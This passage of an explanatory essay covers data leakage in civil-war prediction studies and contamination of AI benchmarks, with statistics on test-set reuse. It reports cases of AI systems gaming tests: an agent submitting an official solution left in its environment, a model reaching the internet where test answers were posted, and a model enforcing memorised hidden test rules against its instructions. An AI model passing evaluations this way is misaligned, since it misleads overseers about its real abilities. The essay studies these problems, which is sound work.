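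Guessing would have scored about 0.015 on those years, so the forest had some predictive power. But most of its apparent success came from predicting cases in its own training data. The result does not show whether a forest beats a logit, because all six procedures used forests.

In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2018) conceded that two of their figures were wrong but denied having skipped the out-of-sample test. They said a team member had posted the wrong code and data for it and later lost parts of the originals. They rebuilt both from scratch and got results similar to those in the article. They wrote that an exact match was impossible because both the random forest and their method of filling in missing values involve chance.

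They also objected to dividing the data at 1989. The end of the Cold War changed the global pattern of civil wars unusually sharply, so a model fitted to earlier years might do badly on later ones without being overfitted. The objection is fair for a test on a single period, but it explains only part of the fall. When Wang cross-validated the forest on all the years, so that each fold mixed Cold War cases with later ones, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.14, still only about a third of 0.43.

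On the main question, the team wrote, "We stand by our findings." They argued that the area under the ROC curve shows the forest's advantage more fairly than accuracy does. They added that Wang's replication supported them, and that Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood had reached similar conclusions after splitting the same data at 1989.

### Errors in the four papers that favoured machine learning

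The debate so far had been about how researchers scored the random forest. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found a deeper problem in the data. Their systematic search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, separated training data from test data, and shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan read the code of all 12 and reran the analysis wherever they found an error.

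They found errors in four papers, the same four that claimed complex machine-learning models were better than logits. All four had appeared in leading political science journals. After correction, the complex models did no better than the logits in three of the papers. In the fourth, Wang's comment, the gap in the area under the ROC curve shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The logits performed about as well as the complex models even though their designers built them to explain past wars rather than predict new ones.

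Three of the four papers used the same filled-in dataset, so the four failures are not independent. Kapoor and Narayanan also did not rerun the papers whose code looked sound, so they may have missed errors there. Still, leakage could plausibly explain why errors and claims of superiority occurred together. In *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, an earlier draft of the study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2021) suggest that leakage can put complex patterns into a dataset, which a flexible model can represent better than a logit can. Comparisons contaminated by leakage would then tend to favour the flexible model.

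Records of poor or war-torn countries have many gaps, which researchers often fill with estimates based on the values that are present. Doing this, called imputation, on the training and test data together can leak the test outcomes into the data the model uses to predict them. Suppose the economy shrank by 2 per cent in a typical war year and grew by 3 per cent in a typical peaceful one, and growth is missing for two test cases, one a war and the other peaceful. An imputation method that uses the outcome column will tend to fill in a figure near −2 for the war and near 3 for the peaceful case. A model that has learned to associate shrinking economies with war then gets both cases right, although nobody measured growth in either.

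Muchlinski and colleagues imputed their training and test data together in this way. The damage was severe because more than 95 per cent of the values in their test set were missing. For 70 of the 90 variables, the test set had no real values. The article did not mention this, and neither critique identified the joint imputation, which remained in the revised code. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it by imputing the two sets separately.

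Imputing missing values across a whole dataset at once is standard practice in studies that aim to explain past wars, because they have no test set to protect. The team carried this practice into a predictive study, where it broke the separation between training and test data that the test depended on.

**Reusing an imputed dataset.** Muchlinski and colleagues had also filled in the missing values in their main dataset, which covers 1945–2000, and posted the completed version. Colaresi and Mahmood split that version into training and test sets, and Wang cross-validated on it. Both studies kept test rows separate from training rows, but the imputation had already passed information between the two sets of rows.

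The two studies that Muchlinski and colleagues cited in their defence therefore shared a flaw that made flexible models look better. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that reusing a dataset without checking how it was built can lend false support to an exaggerated claim. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg also used the completed file in their reanalysis, so even their figure of 0.07 may be somewhat too high.

Aaron Kaufman, Peter Kraft and Maya Sen included civil war as a further example in a paper mainly about forecasting US Supreme Court decisions. As predictors, they used every column except the outcome from the dataset that Fearon and Laitin had assembled. Several of those columns recorded civil wars as other researchers had counted them, so a model could predict the outcome from other records of the same thing.

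When Kapoor and Narayanan removed these columns, the machine-learning models lost their advantage over the logit. None of the models then beat a rule that predicts war if there was war the previous year and peace otherwise. Kaufman and colleagues had also treated the difference between 98.7 and 99.0 per cent accuracy as important without testing whether chance could explain it.

Random cross-validation folds mix the years, so a model that predicts a war in 1975 may have learned from data for 1976 and 1990, which no forecaster in 1975 would have had. Wang cross-validated this way, as did Kaufman and colleagues. It is unclear how much this inflates results in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan say that researchers disagree, and they kept the shuffled folds in their main corrections so that the old and new figures would cover the same wars. Shuffling is harmless for a claim about which kinds of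 country-year tend to see war, but a claim to forecast war needs a test on later years.

### Eight types of leakage

Civil-war research was not unusual. Kapoor and Narayanan also collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers in all. By May 2024 their running list on the project's web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. They sort the errors into eight types:

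| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Scoring a model on the data used to fit it |
| Preprocessing on training and test data together | Filling in missing values before splitting the data |
| Choosing predictors on training and test data together | Keeping the ten factors most correlated with war in the whole dataset, then splitting it |
| Duplicates | The same record appearing in both sets |
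| Illegitimate predictors | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Temporal leakage | Testing a forecast on years before those used for fitting |
| Dependence between the two sets | Testing on tissue images from patients in the training set, when the claim concerns new patients |
| Sampling bias in the test set | Leaving borderline cases out of a test of autism diagnosis |

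Sampling bias gives the model no information about the test data, and earlier writers did not count it as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because, like other leakage, it makes performance look better than it would be in the population that the claim is about. Testing on the wrong cases can mislead as badly as contamination, even when the training and test data are properly separated. Their wider definition is useful because it makes researchers say which population they mean.

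### A test with eleven wars

Even a test free of leakage can be too small to support the conclusion. Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis reported that their model, which forecasts civil war using theories about how conflicts escalate, did better than several alternatives on held-out data. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.85 for forecasts one month ahead, but the test set contained only 11 onsets of civil war.

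Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew cases at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the area each time. The spread of the results shows how much the figure depends on which cases happened to be in the test set. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95 for the best model and from 0.64 to 0.95 for the next-best, which had an area of 0.82.

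The formula for the area shows why the intervals are so wide. For each onset $i$, let $r_i$ be the share of peaceful cases that the model ranks as less risky than that onset. With 11 onsets, and ignoring ties, the area is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{i=1}^{11} r_i$$

If one of the 11 onsets drops from ranking above 90 per cent of the peaceful cases to ranking above 57 per cent, the area under the ROC curve falls by $0.33/11 = 0.03$, which is the entire difference between 0.85 and 0.82.

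Overlapping intervals do not by themselves show that two models are equally good, because both are tested on the same wars and may do well or badly on the same ones. Kapoor and Narayanan tested the differences directly. The p-values against the four alternatives were 0.26, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.25, so none of the differences was significant. But a test with 11 onsets would probably miss a modest real advantage, so the comparison supports neither side. These calculations also understate the uncertainty, because they treat cases as independent when neighbouring countries and successive months tend to resemble each other.

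A separate dispute concerned how Blair and Sambanis had calculated the area under the ROC curve. Andreas Beger, Richard Morgan and Michael Ward (who had also co-written the 2010 critique of the civil-war logits) pointed out that the reported figures came from smoothed curves. Smoothing replaces the jagged curve from the data with the one that would result if the risk scores for war and for peace each followed a bell-shaped distribution. Blair and Sambanis had said that they smoothed the curves to make them easier to read, but not that they had also calculated the areas from the smoothed curves. They discussed the issue in a published rebuttal.

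Kapoor and Narayanan found that smoothing changed the area under the curve by 0.05, as much as the gap between the best and worst models in the comparison. With the unsmoothed curves, the advantage of Blair and Sambanis's model disappeared. Neither side in the exchange had discussed statistical significance or the uncertainty from having so few wars. Nine of the 12 papers in Kapoor and Narayanan's review gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models.

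### Why outsiders could find the errors

To find the leakage, someone had to go through the code and check which data each step used, because reading the articles would not have exposed it. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg saw the problems in the random-forest study only when they read the article and its code side by side. Rerunning the code is not enough, because faulty code reproduces the faulty result. The journal's staff had rerun the random-forest analysis, and Gill acknowledges that they missed the errors.

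Reviewers can use suspiciously good results to decide which studies to check. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an area under the ROC curve well above 0.9 implausible for predicting the onset of civil war, because even complex models with large datasets have predicted other social outcomes poorly. But reviewers cannot identify the error from a high score alone, and Blair and Sambanis's 0.85 would not have looked suspicious by this standard.

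Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form on which researchers would justify how they separated the data, why each predictor is legitimate and why the test cases represent the population their claim covers. They report that the form would have exposed the leakage in all four civil-war papers. They concede that researchers may fill it in wrongly, and that nobody can check the answers without the code and data. When a field can agree on a common problem, they recommend that an independent party keep the test set secret, because researchers who have the whole dataset while building a model can contaminate the test without noticing.

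Fifteen papers met the review's other conditions, but three of them had not shared complete code and data, so nobody outside those teams can tell whether information from the test data leaked into training. Readers of AI evaluation reports often have the same problem, because the developer has published the score but not the training data or the code that produced the score.

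## Test questions that reach the model before or during the test

An outside evaluator without access to an AI model's training data cannot tell whether it included the test questions, and so cannot certify that a test was out-of-sample. Even the developer may be unsure, because pre-training data run to trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words). Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that it is hard at this scale to verify that no test data got in. AI researchers usually call the leakage of test data into training data "contamination".

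### How questions and answers get in

The simplest way for test questions to reach a model is through copying. The makers of a benchmark publish its questions and answers, other people repost them, and developers collect the pages for pre-training. A public coding benchmark also exposes other material. *TensorBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can extend a large program, lists task descriptions, tests, successful solutions and trajectories (step-by-step records of earlier attempts). Any of these can end up in later models' training data.

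A developer can search its training data for exact copies of test questions and delete them, but this won't catch a blog post that works through a question in different words and gives both the method and the answer. Some benchmarks also draw on events that were public before the benchmark existed. If the task is to fix a bug that programmers fixed years ago, the fix is in the program's public history, and deleting every copy of the benchmark wouldn't remove it.

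During post-training, a developer can also train a model on exercises based on a benchmark, or tune it to the benchmark's answer format, without using any test questions. Qin and colleagues call this "benchmaxxing" and distinguish it from training on the test examples themselves. The distinction is useful for assigning blame, but it is not always clear, since an exercise may be a test question with one number changed. Both practices can also inflate a score in the same way.

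The last way test questions can reach a model is during the test itself. Many systems can search the web while they answer, so a model whose training data were clean can still find the test online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades this kind of leakage by how much it reveals. At the lowest level, the search results include addresses that contain the benchmark's name or a question number. At the next level, a page gives background that narrows down the answer. At the highest level, the page states the answer, and the model only has to copy it. A research project at the University of Mannheim considers public benchmarks hardly suitable for systems that do research online. In August 2026 a model taking a cybersecurity test reached the internet, where, as Chivers reported for the news site Semafor, the answers were freely available.

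The answers may also be inside the test environment. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a coding task in which the evaluators had left the official solution and the hidden tests where the agent could read them. The agent submitted the official solution and checked it against the tests. A regression that predicts war cannot do this, because it has no way to look up whether a war broke out.

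### An experiment with planted copies

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately added test questions to training data to measure the effect on scores. They used MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics whose test set has 5,000 problems with worked solutions. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set. The models had between 34 million and 344 million weights and were trained on 20 tokens per weight, or about 6.9 billion tokens for the largest. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up roughly 2 per cent of the largest model's training data.

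Models that had seen up to ten copies of the problems scored about as badly as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply to the maximum. When the team changed either the wording or the numbers in the problems, scores fell back to the level of models that had seen no copies, which was at most 0.04 per cent. The models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could apply to the altered problems.

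That last result doesn't necessarily extend to more capable models. A model this small can't do competition mathematics however the problems are worded, so it had almost no ability that memorised solutions could add to. The models in evaluation reports can already solve many of the test problems. Leaked solutions raise their scores only on problems they would otherwise get wrong, and the experiment doesn't measure how large that effect is. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that memory and real reasoning would interact in large models in ways they could not observe.

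A single copy did leave a trace, though not in the scores. The team measured each model's average log loss per token on the official solutions, which is low when the model finds the text easy to predict. They fitted a curve for each number of copies $R$:

$$\mathcal{L}(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\, C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used in training, and $E(R)$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. The estimate of $E$ was 3.594 for clean training data and 0.0347 for data with 316 copies of the test. With even one copy, almost all the models had a loss below 3.594. Taken literally, this means that adding a single copy of the test reduced loss more than unlimited computing power would have with clean data. This extends a curve for tiny models to infinite computing power, so the exact claim deserves little weight. But the result shows that leakage can be visible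 in a model's probabilities well before it changes how many answers are right.

Later training can hide the leak again. When the team trained the models on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new, the planted copies became a smaller share of the whole and lost their effect. Further training on MATH's separate set of practice problems made models with fewer than ten planted copies better at predicting the official solutions. It made models with more than ten copies worse, because they had begun to forget the solutions they had memorised. A score that falls after this kind of training could therefore mean that the model is relying less on memorised solutions.

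Reciting a solution from memory is also fragile. A model writes one token at a time, and one wrong token can throw it off. If it has a 99 per cent chance of getting each token right, it completes a 100-token solution 37 per cent of the time and a 400-token solution only 2 per cent of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on token number $t$ of a solution roughly follows $E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$. Adding this up over $T$ tokens gives the chance of completing the solution:

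$$P(T) \approx \exp\Big(-\sum_{t=2}^{T}\big(E + A\,t^{-\alpha}\big)\Big)$$

If $E$ is clearly above zero, the sum keeps growing and long recitations almost always fail. If $E$ is close to zero and $\alpha$ is above 1, the sum levels off, because the model's uncertainty about each successive token falls faster than the errors accumulate. A heavily contaminated model can then recite solutions of any length.

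The team could disrupt this by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of lightly contaminated models by about half and those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. An unusually steep fall is therefore a hint of memorisation, but not proof, because a model that is working out the answer also makes more mistakes at higher temperatures.

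### Models that wrote out the rest of the test

Qin and colleagues looked for leakage that nobody had planted. They tested four base models, which have been through pre-training but not post-training: ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from Baidu, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base.

Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and then a question. The model answers and, if nothing stops it, keeps writing more questions in the same format. A model that had never seen the test would have to invent those questions. Qin and colleagues switched off the signals that normally end an answer, ran models on 20 benchmarks, and compared the models' output with the rest of each test set.

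ERNIE often wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with the correct answers. In one output for OpenBookQA, a set of school-level science questions, 14 of the next 15 questions matched the test set completely. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs, both ERNIE and MiMo reproduced a problem, including its original misspelling of "example" as "examble".

The rule for counting a leak was strict. The model had to produce the complete question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the official answer together. For HumanEval this meant the official program itself, since another program that worked did not count. Qin and colleagues ignored differences in spacing and capital letters but accepted no paraphrases, and they left out everything that was already in the prompt. These are the shares of some of the test sets that leaked under this rule:

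| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1,319 | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 448 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (college subjects) | 14,042 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
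| HumanEval+ (same programs, more tests) | 164 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |

The high figures are hard to explain without exposure to the test, except on WinoGrande. That benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ by a single word, so a model that has just read one sentence can produce the other. All four models "leaked" between 12.6 and 14.4 per cent of it, and Qin and colleagues do not treat those matches as evidence of exposure.

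The low figures are less informative. ERNIE wrote out 98.8 per cent of the questions in HumanEval+, which contains the same 164 problems as HumanEval. The table gives a rate of only 6.1 per cent for HumanEval+ because ERNIE seldom gave the official program from that version of the dataset. The output limit also varied, from 256 tokens for MMLU to 4,096 for GPQA, so the rates are not strictly comparable across benchmarks. Qin and colleagues warn that a rate of zero does not prove that the training data were clean.

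### From first place to last

Qin and colleagues rescored ordinary test runs to estimate how much leaked questions had raised the models' scores. They counted every leaked question as wrong and kept the total number of questions the same. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models.

The ranking depends heavily on this adjustment, because it marks leaked questions wrong even if the model could have solved them without the leak. HumanEval problems are fairly easy, and Hy3 scores 88.7 per cent on them with few signs of leakage. The adjustment lowers MiMo's score from 98.8 to 25.8 per cent, which is surely far below its real ability.

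One alternative is to leave out the leaked questions. If a share $\ell$ of a benchmark leaked, and the model scores $S_0$ with those questions marked wrong, then it scores $S_0/(1-\ell)$ on the remaining questions. The last row below applies this formula to the published figures. The third row uses Qin and colleagues' looser rule, which counts reproducing the question alone as a leak.

| Average over 20 benchmarks | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
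|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Leaked questions marked wrong, strict rule | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |
| Leaked questions marked wrong, looser rule | 74.45 | 76.41 | 71.06 | 60.93 |
| Leaked questions left out, strict rule | about 78 | about 80 | about 80 | about 84 |

ERNIE still ranks first when the leaked questions are left out. But this version errs in the other direction, because it treats every question the probe missed as unseen. A model that can recite 85 per cent of OpenBookQA in order has very probably seen the other 15 per cent. Excluding the leaked questions also leaves ERNIE with only six HumanEval problems, all of which it gets right.

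GPQA-Main is the most revealing case because most of its questions showed no sign of leakage. ERNIE's original score was 59.2 per cent, against 47.5 to 50.9 per cent for the other three models. Using the formula, its estimated score is about 76 per cent on the questions it could recite and 50 per cent on the rest. So ERNIE is level with its competitors on the rest, and its whole lead on this benchmark comes from questions it had evidently seen.

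The models' order on the average across all 20 benchmarks remains uncertain. ERNIE's true average is probably below 85, and it could be below 68.55 only if the probe missed many leaks. Where it falls between those numbers depends on how many of the leaked questions ERNIE could have solved anyway. Even the cleaner models' losses are partly an artefact, because more than a third of the drop for DeepSeek and Hy3 comes from WinoGrande, where matches are not evidence of leakage.

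### Rules that were only in the hidden tests

Leakage in post-training is harder to prove because a model may learn what a benchmark rewards without being able to recite its contents. The clearest evidence so far concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Terminal-Bench, which gives agents practical tasks on a computer. The agent reads each task's instructions but doesn't see the tests that check its work.

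Joachim Schaeffer (not the Schaeffer who led the MATH experiment) and Tilman Räuker published the original report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, at R40 Research on 3 November 2026. According to Qin and colleagues' summary, in 23.3 per cent of its attempts K3.1 Pro cited rules that existed only in the hidden tests as though they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

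Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a version in which the Terminal-Bench team had repaired faulty tasks and removed ones that had become too easy. They gave each model one attempt per task, and another AI model judged whether the tested model had stated a hidden rule. K3.1 Pro stated one on 9 of 63 tasks and K3 on 1. If the two models were equally prone to this, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. When Qin and colleagues prompted the models to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro stated a hidden rule in 34 of 66 cases and K3 in 6.

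Some of these cases could be good guesses. One task is to write a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale, and its instructions do not mention vocal ranges. K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Harmony textbooks give conventional ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass, so a model trained on them might list the ranges without having seen the test, especially when asked for a list of rules. K3's handful of hits suggests that guessing, or an over-generous judge, accounts for part of the total.

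Guessing does not easily explain why the newer model does it so much more often. K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3 (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the two share the same base, and the main difference is that Moonshot gave the new model much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. K3 should therefore have learned whatever K3.1 Pro learned about Bach in pre-training. A model that was only guessing at the rules would also have little reason to keep to its guess after reading an instruction that contradicted it.

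In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt tasks and adjusts its weights to favour whatever earns a reward, such as passing a test. A model that practised on Terminal-Bench tasks, or close copies, could learn the hidden rules from its passes and failures alone. A search of the training data for the text of the tests would then find nothing. It is unknown whether this happened at Moonshot, and Qin and colleagues call the results only signs of leakage.

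### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

A memorised detail helps a model most when a test requires something the question does not mention. In February 2026 OpenAI found that such tests were common in SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely cited coding benchmarks, which it had helped to create. The original SWE-bench uses real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the program from before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies tests it cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

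OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers re-examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, such as a function with a specific name that the bug report never gave. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the bug report had left out. The remaining faulty problems had other faults.

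The 138 problems were the hard ones, so the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that this rate amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the 500. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 per cent six months earlier.

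A model that has memorized the official repair can pass even the faulty tests. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. Those 31 are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. One of them required a new setting called `edit_only` in Django, a popular tool for building websites. The bug report did not specify this setting, but GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1.

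It's debatable whether that counts as leakage. An experienced Django programmer might know the same fact from the release notes, and such knowledge is useful at work. But the test was meant to measure whether a model can repair a program from a bug report, and GPT-5.2 passed by remembering what happened later. All benchmarks built from past events have this problem, as would a test of whether a language model can predict the wars of the 1990s.

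OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 rounds, varying its approach to see what they could recall. Because GPT-5 had the official solution, OpenAI used a second AI judge to check that GPT-5's questions did not reveal too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. GPT-5.2 produced the exact repair for one problem from a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another problem word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of a repair from only the problem's identification number.

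This shows that all three developers' models had seen some of the problems, but not how many, because OpenAI published examples without a rate. OpenAI also writes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training. That may well be true, but nobody can correct a score for this effect using only a few examples.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure had found less leakage and no complete repairs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI withdrew this recommendation in July 2026, after an audit estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. The main problem was the quality of the tasks, which no check for leakage would have caught.

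### What the detection methods can establish

Several other methods try to detect leakage from a model's behaviour. They differ in the access they need and in how easily they give a wrong answer:

| Method | Access needed | What a positive result means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for test questions | The training data | The data contain a copy | Misses paraphrases and rules learned from rewards |
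| Measure the log loss on the test questions | The model's probabilities | The model finds the text unusually predictable | Simple or conventional text is predictable anyway |
| Compare the published order of the questions with shuffled orders | The model's probabilities | The model has probably read the test file | Misses copies scattered over many pages |
| Give the first half of a question and ask for the rest | The model's answers | The model may have seen the question | The first half may give the rest away |
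| Let the model write on past its answer | Ideally a base model | The model has seen the questions it reproduces | Misses what the model has learned but does not recite |
| Question the model persistently | The model's answers and the official solutions | The model recalls details that nobody gave it | Depends on the questioner's skill and restraint |

Evaluators can also rewrite the questions and see whether the score falls, as MaxxBench does for coding tasks.

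All of these methods are better at finding leakage than at ruling it out. If a model reproduces a long question exactly, including its misspelling, that is close to proof that it has seen the question. Failure to reproduce one proves little, because the planted-copy experiment showed that a model can take in a test without its answers showing it. The methods that need the least cooperation from the developer also tend to give the weakest evidence. Outsiders could run the continuation test on ERNIE because Baidu had published the base model, but the companies with the most capable models generally don't publish theirs.

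A model that has read a test question may still work out the answer, so exposure does not always inflate its score. A score may also be inflated by a source that no probe will find, such as a blog post. The only direct way to estimate the inflation is to compare the model's score with its score on questions it cannot have seen.

For benchmarks that draw on public material, OpenAI recommends password-protecting the files and marking them with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can use to find and filter out the files. Qin and colleagues want developers to routinely report how they removed test data and to publish adjusted scores. Both measures depend on the developer, which has to run the filter and is usually the only party that can check whether it worked.

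## Many developers and repeated attempts on one test set

A developer could remove every copy of a test from its training data and still end up with a model fitted to that test, because every score gives a little information about the test questions. If developers use scores to decide what to build next, which version to keep and which results to publish, this information shapes the models they release. Reusing a test set this way can make its scores a less reliable measure of performance on new questions, even if no developer ever sees the test questions.

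### The best of twenty equal variants

Suppose a developer trains 20 variants of a model, each of which would answer 70 per cent of all questions of some kind correctly. It scores them on 500 questions. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205,$$

or about 2 percentage points. Some variants will be lucky, and the developer keeps the one at the top. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the variants' errors are independent, the best one will therefore score about 73.8 per cent on average. On new questions it will fall back to 70.

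In practice the errors are correlated, as they are for versions of a civil-war model scored on the same folds. If each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the average excess is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be if the errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.75, it is 1.9 points instead of 3.8.

Variants also differ in real ability. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) allows for this in a study of AI systems that propose changes to themselves, test them and keep the ones that seem to help. When the test questions are fresh, the best of $K$ candidates looks better than it is by an average of

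$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is 1.87 when $K$ is 20, as above. With no real differences, the formula again gives an overstatement of 3.8 points. If half of the variance is real, $\sigma$ rises to 2.9 points and the overstatement falls to 2.7 points. The chosen variant is also 2.7 points better than the average variant, so choosing by score was worthwhile even though the chosen variant's score is too high.

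A loop that accepts every measured gain can also make a system worse. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by exactly one standard error. It will still appear to help about 16 per cent of the time, and when it does, its measured effect will be too high by 1.53 standard errors on average.

### A guarantee for models fixed in advance

Statisticians can limit how far any of the 20 scores is likely to be from the truth. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from Hoeffding's inequality. For one model chosen without any reference to the $n$ test questions, the probability that its score misses its true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. For $k$ such models, the probability that at least one score misses by that much is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, $2ke^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and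 solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 20 models, 500 questions and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 0.08. With 95 per cent confidence, all 20 scores, including the highest, are within about 8 points of their true values. The 3.8 points above were an average, whereas this is a bound that holds however the models' errors are related.

The margin grows slowly with the number of models because it depends on the logarithm of that number. With 500 questions, the margin is 6 points for one model and 13 for a million. The number of questions matters more. With 10,000 questions, the margin for 20 models falls below 2 points.

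### When later models depend on earlier scores

The guarantee assumes that nobody used the test to choose the models. A developer that looks at 20 scores and builds a twenty-first model from the best three breaks this assumption. The new model depends on which questions happened to be in the test, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to its score on that test.

Blum and Hardt show that repeated attempts on one test set can badly inflate a score. An entrant who knows nothing about the subject could submit 1,000 sheets of random answers to a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions and get a score for each. About half the sheets would score above 50 per cent, averaging 50.6 per cent. The entrant could then answer each question by majority vote among those sheets. This combines their small leads into a final sheet that gets about 61 per cent of the questions right, though the entrant would still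 get about 50 per cent on new questions. That gap of 11 points is far larger than the margin of less than 4 points that the formula gives for 1,001 models fixed in advance.

An honest analyst can also overfit to held-out data by using it to choose variables. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 variables of random noise. The analyst looks for variables that correlate with the outcome in the training data and keeps those that show the same correlation in the held-out data. A classifier built from 500 of these variables scored over 63 per cent on the same held-out cases, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent.

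One way to restore the guarantee is to set $k$ to the number of models that the scores could have led to. A score on 500 questions can take 501 values. After seeing 19 scores, a developer could have arrived at any of $501^{19}$ models, and the margin for the twentieth grows to about 35 points, which is too wide to be useful. If the developer learned only whether each model beat the previous best, there would be at most $2^{19}$ possibilities and the margin would be about 13 points. Developers can therefore reuse a test set more times if they get less feedback from each attempt.

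### Two ways to limit feedback

Dwork and colleagues' method, the reusable holdout, lets an analyst consult the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the program computes its accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the training accuracy. It adds some random noise to the threshold, so that the analyst can't work out exactly where it lies.
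3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out accuracy with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, the program stops answering.

An analyst whose models generalise well learns from Thresholdout only that their training and held-out accuracies are close. Thresholdout also adds noise, a method taken from differential privacy, which is a set of techniques for publishing statistics without revealing much about any single record. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of models an analyst can check this way grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them overfit. In the experiment on data that was pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the false result, although its answers could be off by up to 4 points.

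The method compares held-out accuracy with training accuracy. This makes sense for a classifier trained on labelled examples of the same task, but it's less clear what the training accuracy would be for a chatbot trained mostly on web text.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public contests, and it doesn't use the training data at all:

1. The organiser keeps a record of the best published score.
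2. When a new model beats that score by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old best score again.

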